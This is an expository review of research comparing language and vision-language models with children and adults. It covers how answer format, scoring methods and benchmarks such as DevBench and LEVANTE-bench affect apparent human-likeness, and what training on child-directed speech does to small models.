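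Pronouns give a more detailed test of whether models share human asymmetries. In "Mary frightened Anna because she...", readers tend to take "she" to be Mary, but how people interpret pronouns does not fully match when they choose to use them. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) reports that some models reproduce this difference and that larger ones are more likely to. The result also depended on the wording of the prompt, so a human-like asymmetry in a model could be partly due to that wording.

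### Models that write better than they choose

West, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, argue that models are better at generating than at understanding. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then the leading models, on 13 sets of language tasks, including continuing a dialogue, summarising an article and answering questions about a text. In one version of each task the model wrote a response, and in another it chose one from a list. Three crowd workers judged whether each written response, from a model or a person, was acceptable, and the majority decided. Other workers took the multiple-choice versions.

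On 10 of the 13 sets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing and worse at choosing, and on seven of those sets both models did. The paradox is about how models compare with people, so it can hold alongside the demand gap. According to the formal hypothesis, if a model and a person generate equally well, the person will understand better. Suppose a model gets 80 per cent when writing and 85 when choosing, while people get 70 and 95. The model does better with options, as Hu and Frank would expect, and still fits the paradox.

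Hu and Frank offer a different reply, that the distractors may have been unusually hard. West and colleagues found that the distractors made a large difference. With easy distractors, taken from summaries of other articles, GPT-4 chose the right summary every time. To make hard ones, the researchers changed up to two names or other details in the source and had GPT-4 summarize the altered version. With these, GPT-4 chose correctly only 19 per cent of the time, while people stayed accurate.

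A score of 19 per cent is below chance for any list of five options or fewer, so something may have drawn GPT-4 towards the wrong answers. GPT-4 had written those answers itself, and may have assigned them a higher probability than a summary written by a person. That supports Hu and Frank's objection for this task. But West and colleagues made hard distractors for only two of the 13 sets and used existing options for the others where they could, so the objection can't simply be extended to all the tasks, although some of the existing options, such as those in HellaSwag, were also designed to fool models. The objection also doesn't explain why people coped with the hard summaries.

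How the researchers marked the written answers may matter just as much. The crowd workers could accept any of the many reasonable ways to continue a conversation, but the multiple-choice version had only one correct answer. A model that nearly always writes a good continuation can still choose wrongly if the listed answer is an unusual sentence and a distractor is a common one.

GPT-4's results on a writing task in the same study fit this explanation. When it had to write under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in fixed positions, it was often better at judging whether its sentence obeyed the rules than at obeying them. Few sentences satisfy such rules, but it is easy to check whether a given sentence does. Models were also no better at generating pictures than at choosing them. On a set of difficult descriptions called DrawBench, the image generator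 Midjourney produced a matching picture for 63 per cent of the descriptions, even with four attempts at each. The best matching model chose the right picture out of two 85 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent after correction for guessing. The difference between 63 and 69 per cent is small, and the choice test used only descriptions for which Midjourney had succeeded.

West and colleagues also asked models about text the models had just written, and people answered these questions more accurately than the models did. Some individual examples are less convincing. In one, GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who spent years "sketching designs" and then built a house from a plan drawn by one of them, Bob. Asked how often Bob had sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentioned one sketch. The researchers count this answer as an error, but it is a defensible reading of the story.

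### Multiple choice and free response in newer models

Most recent comparisons find that answer options still raise scores considerably. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on details from the day's news, with web search on. They asked one day's questions both with five options and without any. The chatbots averaged 86.9 per cent with options and about 70 per cent without. Correcting for guessing lowers the first figure to 84 per cent, so most of the gap remains.

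The chatbots ranked in the same order in both formats, but the weakest scored 22 points lower without answer options and the strongest 11 to 13 points lower. This resembles Hu and Frank's shrinking gap, and guessing may again explain much of it. Over the main two-week test, the weakest chatbot scored 69 per cent and the strongest about 95. If they scored about the same on the day of the format check, correcting for guessing reduces the weakest chatbot's gap by roughly 8 points, to about 14, and the strongest's by only 1, to between 10 and 12.

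Options can also help a model work out an answer. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared formats across 27 models and 15 sets of questions. When models had to finish their written reasoning before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how they did without options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than in free response, because they used information in the options. Hu and Frank's base models could not do this, because their forced-choice scores came directly from the probabilities. A larger model may therefore be better both at answering unaided and at using the options, so the gap between formats can grow or shrink as models get larger.

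*STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, also hid the options until the model had finished reasoning. Models sometimes calculated a wrong number but got the question right by choosing the closest option. For questions about maximising profit, random guessing explained most of the remaining advantage of having options. In one group of questions, GPT-4o did better without options, apparently because it reasoned well but then failed to match its result to an option.

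*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) tested models on the same problems in two formats, choosing an answer or computing one. The researchers accepted any computed value within 20 per cent of the right one, corrected the multiple-choice scores for guessing, and removed problems with faulty answer keys. After these adjustments, the multiple-choice scores were still 12 to 27 points higher. Removing the faulty problems had raised the computed scores by 6 to 18 points and the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, since a model can still pick the listed answer when that answer is wrong. For the weakest models, the study treats the gap as an upper limit on the effect of the format.

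Open generation has its own marking problems. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) used another language model to compare each free answer about a picture with a single reference answer. On A-OKVQA, a set of everyday questions, Qwen2.5-VL scored higher than the older LLaVA-1.5 with options (87 per cent to 67) but slightly lower without them (30 to 33). However, all five models with reported scores got between 30 and 35 per cent in open generation, which suggests that something other than ability limited their scores. Many questions may have had several reasonable answers, and the marker may have accepted only one. On another set, LLaVA-1.5 did 8 points better without options.

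*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that when language models mark free answers only by checking them against a reference answer, even fairly small models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. This makes free-response tests practical on a large scale, provided that each question has one answer that the reference captures.

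Average scores can hide how differently models respond to individual items. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on long recordings and set aside the 39 per cent of cases with partly correct free answers. The model succeeded in both formats in 21 per cent of all cases and failed in both in 15 per cent. It succeeded only with answer options in 19 per cent and only without them in 6 per cent. Among the cases not set aside, the model therefore failed to answer freely in almost half of those where it chose the right option, and succeeded in more than a quarter of those where it chose a wrong one.

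Guessing could explain many of the items that models got right only when they saw the options, but not those they got right only without them. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer in their own words, but four of them chose a more dramatic wrong answer when they saw the options.

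## Children and vision-language models given the same picture-choice tasks

A text-only model can't take a picture test, so most of the comparisons so far either put the task into words or tested models without children. Vision-language models accept pictures, so researchers can give them a child's vocabulary or grammar test almost unchanged. Researchers still have to decide how to compare a child's look or touch with a model's numerical output. Their choice affects which models seem child-like and can make a model that knows nothing resemble a toddler.

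### From looks and touches to shares

DevBench, the collection of seven tasks by Tan and colleagues, compares patterns of answers instead of total scores. Suppose 100 children hear "swordfish" and see four pictures. If 80 touch the swordfish, 15 the most similar distractor, 4 the next and 1 the last, the response distribution is 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01. In a looking test, the distribution is the proportion of time children spent looking at each picture.

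The model gives each picture a matching score, and the formula with β turns these scores into shares. Tan and colleagues then calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σ_i h_i · ln(h_i / q_i)

Here h_i is the children's share for picture i and q_i is the model's. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the model gives little to a picture that many children chose. The reported figure is the average over all T trials, at the single value of β that makes this average smallest:

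D* = min_β (1/T) Σ_t D_t(β)

β is what the field calls a temperature setting. Tan and colleagues fit it because a model's scores may be on a different scale from people's choices. One model's scores of 2 and 1 may express the same preference as another's 20 and 10.

Fitting β removes differences in overall confidence but leaves differences between trials. Suppose a model scores the right picture higher by the same margin on two trials, while the children split 95 to 5 on one and 60 to 40 on the other. Any β gives the right picture the same share on both trials, and the best-fitting share is 77.5 per cent. The divergences are then 0.118 and 0.077, an average of 0.097. The model could match the children more closely only if its margin were smaller on the second trial than on the first.

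Confident mistakes add a lot to the divergence. If 95 per cent of children choose correctly on every trial, and a model scores the right picture higher on three trials out of four and the wrong one higher on the fourth, always by the same margin, the divergence is 0.39 even with the best β. A model that splits its choices evenly on every trial gets 0.495, which isn't much worse.

### How close the models came

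Four of the seven tasks ask for a choice between pictures. Tan and colleagues randomly split the participants in half 1,000 times and used the median divergence between the halves as the benchmark for a good score. Their benchmark for a bad score was OpenCLIP, a large matching model, with random weights.

| Task | Participants | Human baseline | Closest model | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
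| Looking-while-listening | 294 children, about 1½ to 2½ years | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Picture vocabulary | 1,780 people, from age 3 to adults | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| Grammar (TROG) | 514 children, 11 to 12 years | 0.028 | 0.576 | 0.908 |
| Word order (Winoground) | 171 adults | none | 0.250 | 0.258 |

Tan and colleagues warn against comparing raw divergences between datasets. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from the random baseline to the human baseline a model covers. The closest model covers 86 per cent of that distance on vocabulary and 38 per cent on grammar. On looking-while-listening, the model BridgeTower does slightly better than the human baseline. This doesn't necessarily mean it predicts toddlers' looking better than other toddlers do, because the human baseline compares two halves of the participants and the smaller samples make it a little pessimistic. On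 Winoground, all nine models score within 0.01 of one another and of the random network, so the task can't separate them.

The grammar test uses sentences such as "The brown horse chases the white dog", and most of the wrong pictures show what the same words would mean in a different order, such as a brown dog chasing a white horse. BLIP, the closest model, chose the right picture 60 per cent of the time. CLIP-large did so 37 per cent of the time, although it scored 97 per cent on vocabulary. These models recognise the horse and the dog but often confuse which is chasing which. The cartoon drawings may be part of the reason, since CLIP learned mostly from more photographic pictures.

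The children in the grammar result were almost 12 on average, so the large gap is weak evidence of how the models compare with preschoolers. Four-year-olds would make more mistakes, and a weak model would match their answers more easily.

### When ignorance looks child-like

Consider a model that knows nothing and gives two pictures the same score. Whatever β is, its shares are 50 and 50. If toddlers look at the named picture 60 per cent of the time, the divergence is

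0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020

If older children point to the right picture 95 per cent of the time, it is

0.95 · ln(0.95/0.5) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.5) = 0.610 − 0.115 = 0.495

The model guesses at random in both cases but appears about 25 times closer to the toddlers. The toddlers might know the word and still glance at the other picture. When their looking shows only a weak preference for the correct picture, random guessing therefore appears child-like. A good model also has little room to stand out, because the best possible score is only 0.020 better than the score for random guessing.

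The detailed results follow the same pattern. Among all the models Tan and colleagues tested, the largest divergence was 0.059 from the 18-month-olds, 0.030 from the two-year-olds and 0.174 from the 30-month-olds. These are probably the scores of a model that gives every picture an equal share, because β can fall to zero, which makes any model's shares equal. Such a model would get these scores if the children in the three groups looked at the named picture 67, 62 and 79 per cent of the time on every trial. The lower figure for the two-year-olds doesn't necessarily mean that they knew less, since each group saw different pictures and there were only 28 two-year-olds. The main results average the groups together, which hides how little the two-year-olds' data can distinguish between models.

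In a task without words, infants aged about 4 to 19 months saw pairs of pictures, and the difference in looking time measured how different the two pictures seemed to them. Tan and colleagues correlated these differences with the models' differences for the pictures. The looking-time differences from one half of the infants correlated with those from the other half at 0.251. The random, untrained network correlated with the infants at 0.246, and no trained model did better than 0.138. Perhaps infants' looking depends on simple features such as contrast or colour, to which even an untrained network responds, or the data from 73 infants may be too noisy to tell. Either way, a good match on this task is not evidence that a model has learned what infants learn.

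### Weak models and young children

In the vocabulary task, Tan and colleagues found that less accurate models matched younger children better, and more accurate models matched older children and adults better. OpenCLIP was also most like younger children early in its training and most like older people later. The researchers suggest that children's word knowledge is at first closer to a weaker model's and gradually comes to resemble a stronger one's.

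A model that chooses at random would produce much of this trend. CVCL, which learned from one child's head-camera recordings, got 33 per cent right on vocabulary, not far above the chance level of 25. Its divergence was 0.468 from the youngest group (average age five and a half) and 1.170 from adults. It is much closer to the children on this measure only because they make more mistakes than adults, which spreads their answers more evenly across the choices.

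The divergence gives little weight to whether a model favours the same wrong pictures as children, which would be informative. Suppose 70 per cent of children choose the right picture and 20, 7 and 3 per cent choose the three distractors. An even spread over the four pictures diverges from this by 0.523. A model that assigns 70 per cent to the right picture and 10 per cent to each distractor diverges by only 0.078, which is 85 per cent lower, even though it has learned nothing about which mistakes children make.

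This may explain why models' similarity to people follows their accuracy so closely in DevBench. On the vocabulary task, the two correlate at 0.965 to 0.998, depending on the age group. These correlations come from only eight models, one of which, CVCL, is far less accurate than the rest, so the true relationship is probably weaker. Still, a researcher who wants to know whether a model errs like a child would do better to compare only the wrong choices.

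The vocabulary words on which models and people differed most include "horn" and "net", which have several meanings, and "lollipop", which appeared beside a picture labelled "candy". People mostly chose the intended picture, while the models assigned it a lower probability. Tan and colleagues suggest that people may reason about what the speaker most likely meant. For example, a child can work out that someone who wanted the candy would have said "candy".

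### Two ways to score a model that writes

The models in the main results compute a matching score directly. Models that generate text don't, so Tan and colleagues used two methods to get one. In the yes/no method, they showed the model one picture at a time, asked whether a caption matched it, and subtracted the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes". In the caption method, they gave the model a picture and the instruction "Describe this image", and measured how probable the caption was as a continuation. They also tried asking for a rating from 0 to 100, but the models mostly output 0 or 100.

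| Model | Vocabulary, yes/no | Vocabulary, caption | Grammar, yes/no | Grammar, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA | 96% | 46% | 78% | 47% |
| Kosmos-2 | 25% | 48% | 33% | 44% |
| CogVLM | 44% | 24% | 26% | 18% |
| moondream2 | 35% | 21% | 44% | 15% |
| LLaVA | 18% | 20% | 21% | 23% |

Chance is 25 per cent throughout. TinyLLaVA scores 50 points higher on vocabulary when prompted with a question than when measured directly, whereas Kosmos-2 scores at about chance when prompted and gets nearly half right when measured directly. Hu and Levy found that direct measurement nearly always gave better results than prompting for text-only models, but this evidently doesn't hold for tasks with pictures. One possible reason is that a model trained to describe images in full sentences assigns a low probability to the bare word "dog" after any picture, so the small differences between pictures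 are mostly noise.

TinyLLaVA's divergence on the grammar test is 0.410 with the yes/no method and 0.738 with the caption method, compared with 0.576 for the best matching model. The apparent distance between models and 11-year-olds therefore depends heavily on how the researchers obtain the scores.

LLaVA's results look like those of a model that can't match words to pictures. But Lin, Rust and colleagues ran what appears to be the same version of LLaVA on DevBench in *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) and got 96 per cent on vocabulary and 65 per cent on grammar. Since the tasks are the same, the most likely explanation is that the two teams ran or scored the model differently.

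### Letters instead of matching scores

LEVANTE-bench, by Tan and colleagues, appeared in June 2026. It compares models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12, of whom 1,020 took the tests at school in Colombia, 339 at home in Germany and 188 in a laboratory in Canada. The six tasks cover vocabulary, understanding sentences, mathematics, visual patterns, mental rotation, and reasoning about what other people think and feel. The vocabulary and sentence tasks each offer four pictures to choose from.

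The models replied with a letter. Each model answered every item in at least ten runs, with the options shuffled, so its response distribution comes directly from counting its answers, without fitting β. If a model picks the fox in three runs out of ten, the fox's share is 0.3.

Answering in letters adds a task demand that a child who touches a picture doesn't face. The prompt asked for a reply in JSON, a structured text format, with one field for the letter and another for the reason. The smallest family of models, SmolVLM 2, couldn't produce this reliably, so the team let those models reply with a single letter. In a trial with five small models, average accuracy was slightly lower in JSON (45.7 per cent) than with a bare letter (46.9 per cent).

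The wording of the prompt mattered much more. With the same pictures and words, Qwen 3.5 (0.8 billion parameters) scored 72 per cent on vocabulary using the basic prompt, 84 per cent using the most elaborate one and 48 per cent when told to reason step by step. On sentences, the instruction to reason lowered its score from 36 per cent to 26, about chance level. Small models often ran out of tokens while reasoning, before giving an answer. These results fit Hu and Frank's idea that added demands hurt weaker models most. The team chose a short prompt for the main test to limit the harm to the weakest models' scores.

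### Accuracy and error patterns in LEVANTE-bench

Larger models were generally more accurate. They did relatively well on vocabulary, sentences and mathematics, but every model scored close to chance on mental rotation, and even the commercial models (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash) had trouble with visual patterns. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones, so the low scores may not hold for current models.

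Tan and colleagues then tested whether the same things were hard for models and children. The order of difficulty of the six tasks was closer to the children's for more capable models, though the match was weaker than that between two halves of the children. Within a task, item difficulty for children and for models was mostly positively but weakly correlated. In mathematics, for example, children had particular trouble with fractions, while models did worst at counting objects in a picture. On the sentence task, models and children had more similar strengths and weaknesses across types of sentence.

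To compare errors, the team grouped children by ability, because more able children had seen harder items. On sentences, mathematics and reasoning about other people, larger models made errors more like those of more able children, while the smallest models' errors were closer to those of less able children. Vocabulary showed no such trend, and the match depended more on the particular model.

Part of the trend is built into the measure. When a model never chooses an option that some children chose, the formula for D divides by zero. To prevent this, the team added a trillionth to every share. The result is then finite but very large. Take an item with two options and a model that always answers correctly:

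| Children right | Divergence of a model that is always right | Divergence of an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.18 | 0.495 |
| 80% | 5.03 | 0.193 |

An accurate model will therefore seem closer to more able children, even if its rare mistakes are nothing like theirs, and a model that guesses will seem closer to less able children. On both kinds of item, the guessing model also scores as closer to the children than the model that answers correctly does.

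Ten runs are also too few to estimate a rare error. If children were right 95 per cent of the time, a model that copied them perfectly would make no mistakes in ten runs about 60 per cent of the time, and its divergence would then be 1.18. Its average divergence would be about 0.72. A model that tossed a coin on each run would average about 0.58, and so would look more child-like than the perfect copy. The problem is smaller on hard items, where every option eventually gets chosen. More runs would help, but as Tan and colleagues point out, they need a lot of computing. A remedy that needs less computing would be to add something larger than a trillionth, such as half a choice per option.

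### Replacing a look with a letter

LEVANTE-bench is based on tests in which children choose deliberately. But the BabyVLM-V2 project of Wang and colleagues includes an adaptation of looking-while-listening, a test for infants from 6 to 24 months who can't yet follow an instruction to choose. The model sees two photographs cut from head-camera videos, reads the instruction "Touch the image of 'foot'", and has to write A or B. Infants only have to listen and look, while the model has to understand a written instruction and link letters to pictures to answer correctly.

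The small model that Wang and colleagues trained from scratch scored close to chance on this task. They had left the task out of its training examples to test whether it could generalise, and they attribute its failure to the training method. But the low score may instead be due to a small vocabulary. The model got only 32.4 per cent right on the four-picture vocabulary test, despite over 22,000 training examples for that test. Corrected for guessing, that score corresponds to a vocabulary of about 10 per cent of the words. The two-picture items come from the same material, so a model with that vocabulary should get about 55 per cent of them right, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

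The same model scored 96.4 per cent on a task in which it had to tell a picture from its mirror image and reply A, B or C, so answering with a letter was not the main obstacle either. Its low vocabulary score is therefore fairly good evidence of a small vocabulary. Few comparisons include such a check, though one would be easy to add.

The larger models did not have this trouble with words. GPT-5 scored 95.0 per cent on the vocabulary test, slightly higher than the 11 adults who took it, who scored 91.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues plan to put three of their tasks online for children to do at home, with spoken instructions and large pictures to choose from. They expect their larger survey of children to take a couple of years.

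Letters are also a poor way to report where something is in a picture. *BabyVision*, the test of visual skills, includes a version in which image-generating models draw the answer onto the picture, much as a child might trace a path with a finger. The model doesn't have to describe a position in words, but it does have to draw accurately and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, so it may produce a bad drawing even when it has identified the answer.

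### Words a model has never met

A small model trained on children's recordings has another disadvantage, because the test may contain words that never occur in its training data. Lin and colleagues found that 21 per cent of the words in DevBench's vocabulary task are missing from BabyView, a collection of 863 hours of video from young children's head cameras. For Ego4D, which adults recorded, 24 per cent are missing.

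If these are the words the model has to find, a model that had learned every word in BabyView and guessed on the rest would score 84 per cent. The missing words are a handicap, but they explain little of the actual result. A matching model that Lin and colleagues trained on BabyView scored 30 per cent on the vocabulary task. Even if it guessed on every missing word, it was right on only about 31 per cent of the others.

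Whether words missing from a model's training data make a test unfair depends on the test's purpose. Vocabulary tests are given to find out which words children know, and children haven't heard all of the words in them. If a five-year-old gets "hoe" wrong because they have never come across one, the item still counts. But a comparison of how well children and models learn from the language they are exposed to should leave out words that only one of them has encountered. This requires knowing which words the children have heard, and nobody knows that for most groups of children.

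Lin and colleagues also object that DevBench is too small. Its looking task covers 28 words and its grammar task has 77 trials. A model that guesses on 77 four-picture trials will often score between 15 and 35 per cent, so modest differences between weak models could be due to chance.

Their replacement, Machine-DevBench, has about 3,700 trials using words from the training data, grouped by how often they occur there, from once to more than 512 times. In the noun trials, the model chooses between two pictures from the same category, such as a dog and a cat. Other trials test adjectives and eight kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "The man feeds the cat that is small" against "The man that is small feeds the cat". The two types of model trained on BabyView averaged 53.6 and 50.5 per cent, where chance is 50 per cent, and they did poorly even on words that occurred often in the training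 data.

The same types of model scored higher, at 66.5 and 61.9 per cent, when trained on photographs with written captions. Shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs gradually lowered the scores to chance. This is strong evidence that these models depend on words that match what is in view. Children learn from speech that often doesn't match what they see, and the small models' failure on BabyView suggests that they learn differently from children.

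But Machine-DevBench has no answers from children, so it can only compare models with one another. An image generator made the pictures, and other models removed the unsuitable ones. The word trials include only those in which a model called Perception Encoder scored the right picture above the wrong one. A version of Perception Encoder then got every adjective right on the test. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure could favour models that resemble the ones used to build the test. Across the models they trained, scores on Machine-DevBench correlated strongly with scores on DevBench, which is more reassuring about the ranking of small models than about the top scores.

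### Pictures for children and text for models

Many comparisons with children give the models no pictures. In a well-known 2024 article, *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation*, Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik asked children aged three to seven, adults and several language models to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. For instance, they could choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. People associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. Children mostly chose objects like the teapot. The models of the time did so less often, though they were nearly as good as people at identifying which object went with the usual tool.

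The paper concludes that models are better at reproducing familiar associations than at discovering new uses for things. The models received both questions in writing, so a general difficulty with reading or answering would have affected both, which supports this conclusion. But the children saw animations of the problems, and the lack of pictures matters more for the question about new uses. A child can see that the teapot has a round base, whereas a model that reads the word "teapot" has to recall its shape and realise that it is relevant. Knowing that rulers go with compasses doesn't require seeing either object.

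The difference in format could therefore explain some of the gap between children and models, and newer models might answer differently. Tan and colleagues raise a similar doubt about another collection of children's tasks rewritten for language models, noting that nobody knows how people would perform on the written versions. Describing the teapot problem to five-year-olds without showing them anything would help show whether the format matters. If they chose the ruler more often than children who saw the objects, part of the models' apparent lack of inventiveness would come from not seeing the teapot.

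## Comparing what models and children say

Researchers can also compare the sentences that children and models produce when they aren't given options to choose from. But each child and model produces different sentences, so someone has to decide which sentences are good and what a good sentence shows about the child's or model's grammar.

### Completing a sentence

Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2026), in *Child-directed speech facilitates production, not comprehension, in BabyLMs*, trained five small models, each on 10 million words of a different kind of text. A child hears roughly that many words between the ages of two and five. The first kind was child-directed speech (what adults say to children) from CHILDES, an archive of transcribed conversations. The second was educational web pages, and the third was web sentences of at most six words. The fourth was TinyDialogues, a set of child-adult conversations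 written by GPT-4. The fifth was a mixture of child-directed speech, books, subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether child-directed speech helps a model learn, and most relied on minimal pairs. Bunzeck and Zarrieß added a test of production. They gave each model 100 sentence openings of two to six words, half common in children's speech ("I like to play with my") and half common in web text ("It is one of the most"). They left out openings that were frequent in the matching training text, so that a model couldn't just repeat common phrases from that text. Each model completed each opening three times, with some randomness, and they analyzed only the first sentence of each completion.

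Another language model, a small version of Qwen3, judged whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and sound, answering yes or no without seeing the context. To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,000 completions by hand, and it agreed with 95.9 per cent of their labels. It accepted about 95 per cent of the completions they had accepted and 3 per cent of those they had rejected. If its error rates were the same for every model, a score of 44 per cent should really be about 45, and a score of 93 about 98, so its errors can't explain large differences between models.

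The first two columns of results show the share of acceptable completions, and the other three show accuracy on sets of minimal pairs, where chance is 50 per cent.

| Training text | Child openings | Web openings | BLiMP | Zorro | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 92.8% | 44.1% | 63.7% | 73.8% | 58.6% |
| TinyDialogues | 91.4% | 61.8% | 61.3% | 68.8% | 57.4% |
| Mixture | 80.9% | 37.5% | 67.4% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
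| Short web sentences | 59.9% | 38.2% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 52.9% |
| Web text | 44.1% | 21.1% | 68.0% | 76.6% | 91.0% |

The child-directed model acceptably completes more than twice as many child openings as the web model, but scores lower on all three sets of minimal pairs.

The web model's lead on minimal pairs may be mostly due to vocabulary. It is largest on MultiBLiMP, which takes its sentences from annotated collections of real text. The web model's training text contained about 156,000 different words and the child-directed model's only 40,000, so many of the words in those sentences were probably new to the child-directed model. On Zorro, which uses only words found in CHILDES, the lead shrinks to 2.8 points. The mixture model scored highest on Zorro and also completed most child openings well, so a model can do well in both formats.

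A model can prefer "Every child has studied" to "Every child have studied" without understanding either sentence. Bunzeck and Zarrieß's result on such minimal pairs, which they call a test of comprehension, therefore doesn't contradict the finding that producing words is harder than understanding them for both models and children. More importantly, the researcher chooses the sentences in a minimal pair and can include rare constructions, whereas a model completing a prompt can keep to what it does well. Given "look at the", the child-directed model produced "look at the bear" at one point in its training. The fully trained web model reached the 32-token limit before finishing a long sentence about species, plants and researchers.

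### Short sentences, register and easy completions

Longer sentences offer more chances to make a mistake, and the web model's completions were typically 15 to 20 words long. Suppose the child-directed model writes seven words, the web model writes 17, and every word is equally likely to contain a mistake. A model that gets 92.8 per cent of seven-word completions right should then get 83 per cent of 17-word completions right. Length alone would therefore not explain a score of 44 per cent, although long sentences also tend to need harder grammar.

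The model trained on short web sentences is a more direct check. It did better than the ordinary web model but still completed only 59.9 per cent of the child openings acceptably. The check is imperfect because this model's training text contained about 341,000 different words, each appearing 29 times on average, compared with about 250 times in the child-directed model's text. The training text also had no sentences longer than six words, and a fifth of the openings were already that long. But even if the model failed on all of these, it completed at most 75 per cent of the shorter child openings acceptably, while the child-directed model completed at least 91 per cent.

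On the web openings, short sentences explain much more of the gap between the two kinds of model. Training on short sentences was enough to close most of it. The short-sentence model scored 38.2 per cent, which is not reliably different from the child-directed model's 44.1 per cent.

Register, the style of language that suits a situation, may also have widened the gap on child openings, since a model trained on speech should be good at continuing spoken openings. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the web model should then have had the advantage on web openings, and it came last there.

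Acceptability is also a lenient standard. One of the child-directed model's completions was "In short, the green one?", which a child might say while sorting toys but which doesn't summarise anything. Bunzeck and Zarrieß expect a stricter test of whether completions are appropriate to widen the gap between the models. That is plausible for the child openings, but for the web openings a stricter test could narrow the gap, because the child-directed model may be finishing formal sentences with phrases that don't belong in them.

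The spread of the models' probabilities fits the idea that repetition helps. After "Give me the", the child-directed model gave its most likely next word, "one", a probability of 17 per cent. The web model's most likely word was "opportunity", at 6.6 per cent. The web model's uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 170 equally likely words, compared with 64 for the child-directed model. The results were similar when the models always took the most likely word, so they don't seem to depend on a model drawing a bad word by accident, which a wide spread could cause.

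The success of the TinyDialogues model makes it harder to credit child-directed speech itself, because the conversations it was trained on are invented and differ from real ones. *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (Bunzeck and Padovani, 2026) compared the two. In real conversations with children up to the age of three, 46 per cent of utterances were fragments without a verb phrase, and 9 per cent were complex sentences, with two or more verbs that had their own subjects or objects. In TinyDialogues, between 0 and 30 per cent were fragments and between 51 and 83 per cent were complex sentences, depending on the age of the imagined child. Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that models trained on TinyDialogues may do well because the sentences are unnaturally complete. The invented and real conversations both use a small vocabulary, which may be what helps.

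An experiment shows that a model's own sentences can become more grammatical without a reliable improvement in its minimal-pair scores. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, trained small models on child-directed speech and then rewarded them for sentences that were likely to get a certain response from a caregiver. The most useful response reused the child's sentence structure, as when a child says "I eat" and the caregiver answers "Mommy eats too". This reward made sentences about 8 percentage points more likely to be grammatical for models first trained on a million words, and 6 points for those trained on 10 million. The estimates control for sentence length and invented words. Scores on the minimal-pair tests BLiMP and Zorro didn't reliably improve.

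When Liu and colleagues instead rewarded the models directly for avoiding grammatical errors, both kinds of score went up, so the minimal pairs could detect an improvement. The caregiver-like reward may have taught the models to say more of what they could already say well. Liu and colleagues warn against concluding that the models learned no new grammar from that reward, because the minimal pairs overlap only partly with the errors children make in speech.

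### Which nouns go with both "the" and "a"

Unlike these experiments, *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models*, by Vázquez Martínez and Yang, compares a model's sentences with those of particular children, specifically their use of "the" and "a", which linguists call determiners. The children's sentences come from recordings of 12 English children aged two to three talking with their mothers.

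Children this age rarely say "a" where an adult would say "the", but they may have memorised "the moon" and "a biscuit" as whole phrases. Researchers therefore measure overlap, the share of a child's nouns that appear with both "a" and "the". If a child says "the dog", "a dog", "the moon", "a biscuit" and "a bath", one noun out of four appears with both, so the overlap is 0.25.

Young children's overlap is usually between 0.2 and 0.4, lower than their caregivers'. Some researchers took this as evidence of memorisation. However, a child who says "moon" only once can't use it with both words. Most nouns also have a favourite determiner, since people talk about "the bathroom" but "a bath". If a speaker uses a noun n times and picks its favourite determiner with probability b, the chance of hearing both is

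1 − bⁿ − (1 − b)ⁿ

In a billion words of American English, the determiner each noun takes more often, "the" or "a", accounts for 82 per cent of uses. At that rate, the chance that a noun appears with both is zero if it is said once, 30 per cent if it is said twice and 63 per cent if it is said five times. A speaker who knows that both determiners go with any singular noun can therefore still have a low overlap, which is the share of nouns used with both.

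The full test, which Yang published in 2013, estimates how often each noun occurs from Zipf's law, according to which the second most common noun appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Its only inputs are the number of different nouns, the total number of uses and b. The test predicts an average overlap of 0.242 for the 12 children and 0.320 for their mothers. The actual figures were 0.251 and 0.301. The mothers' overlap was higher mainly because they repeated each noun more often.

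Matching the prediction doesn't prove that a child has the rule. The test takes b from the same speech, so a child who used only one determiner with each noun would have a b of 1 and would pass, because the predicted and real overlap would both be zero. The children's average b of 0.834 rules this out, because it is close to the adult figure. But a child who had memorised "the dog" and "a dog" separately, and used them about as often as adults do, would also pass.

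The averages also don't show some of the variation between children. One boy, Carl, had an overlap of 0.386, below the 0.494 predicted from the test, while most of the others scored above their predictions.

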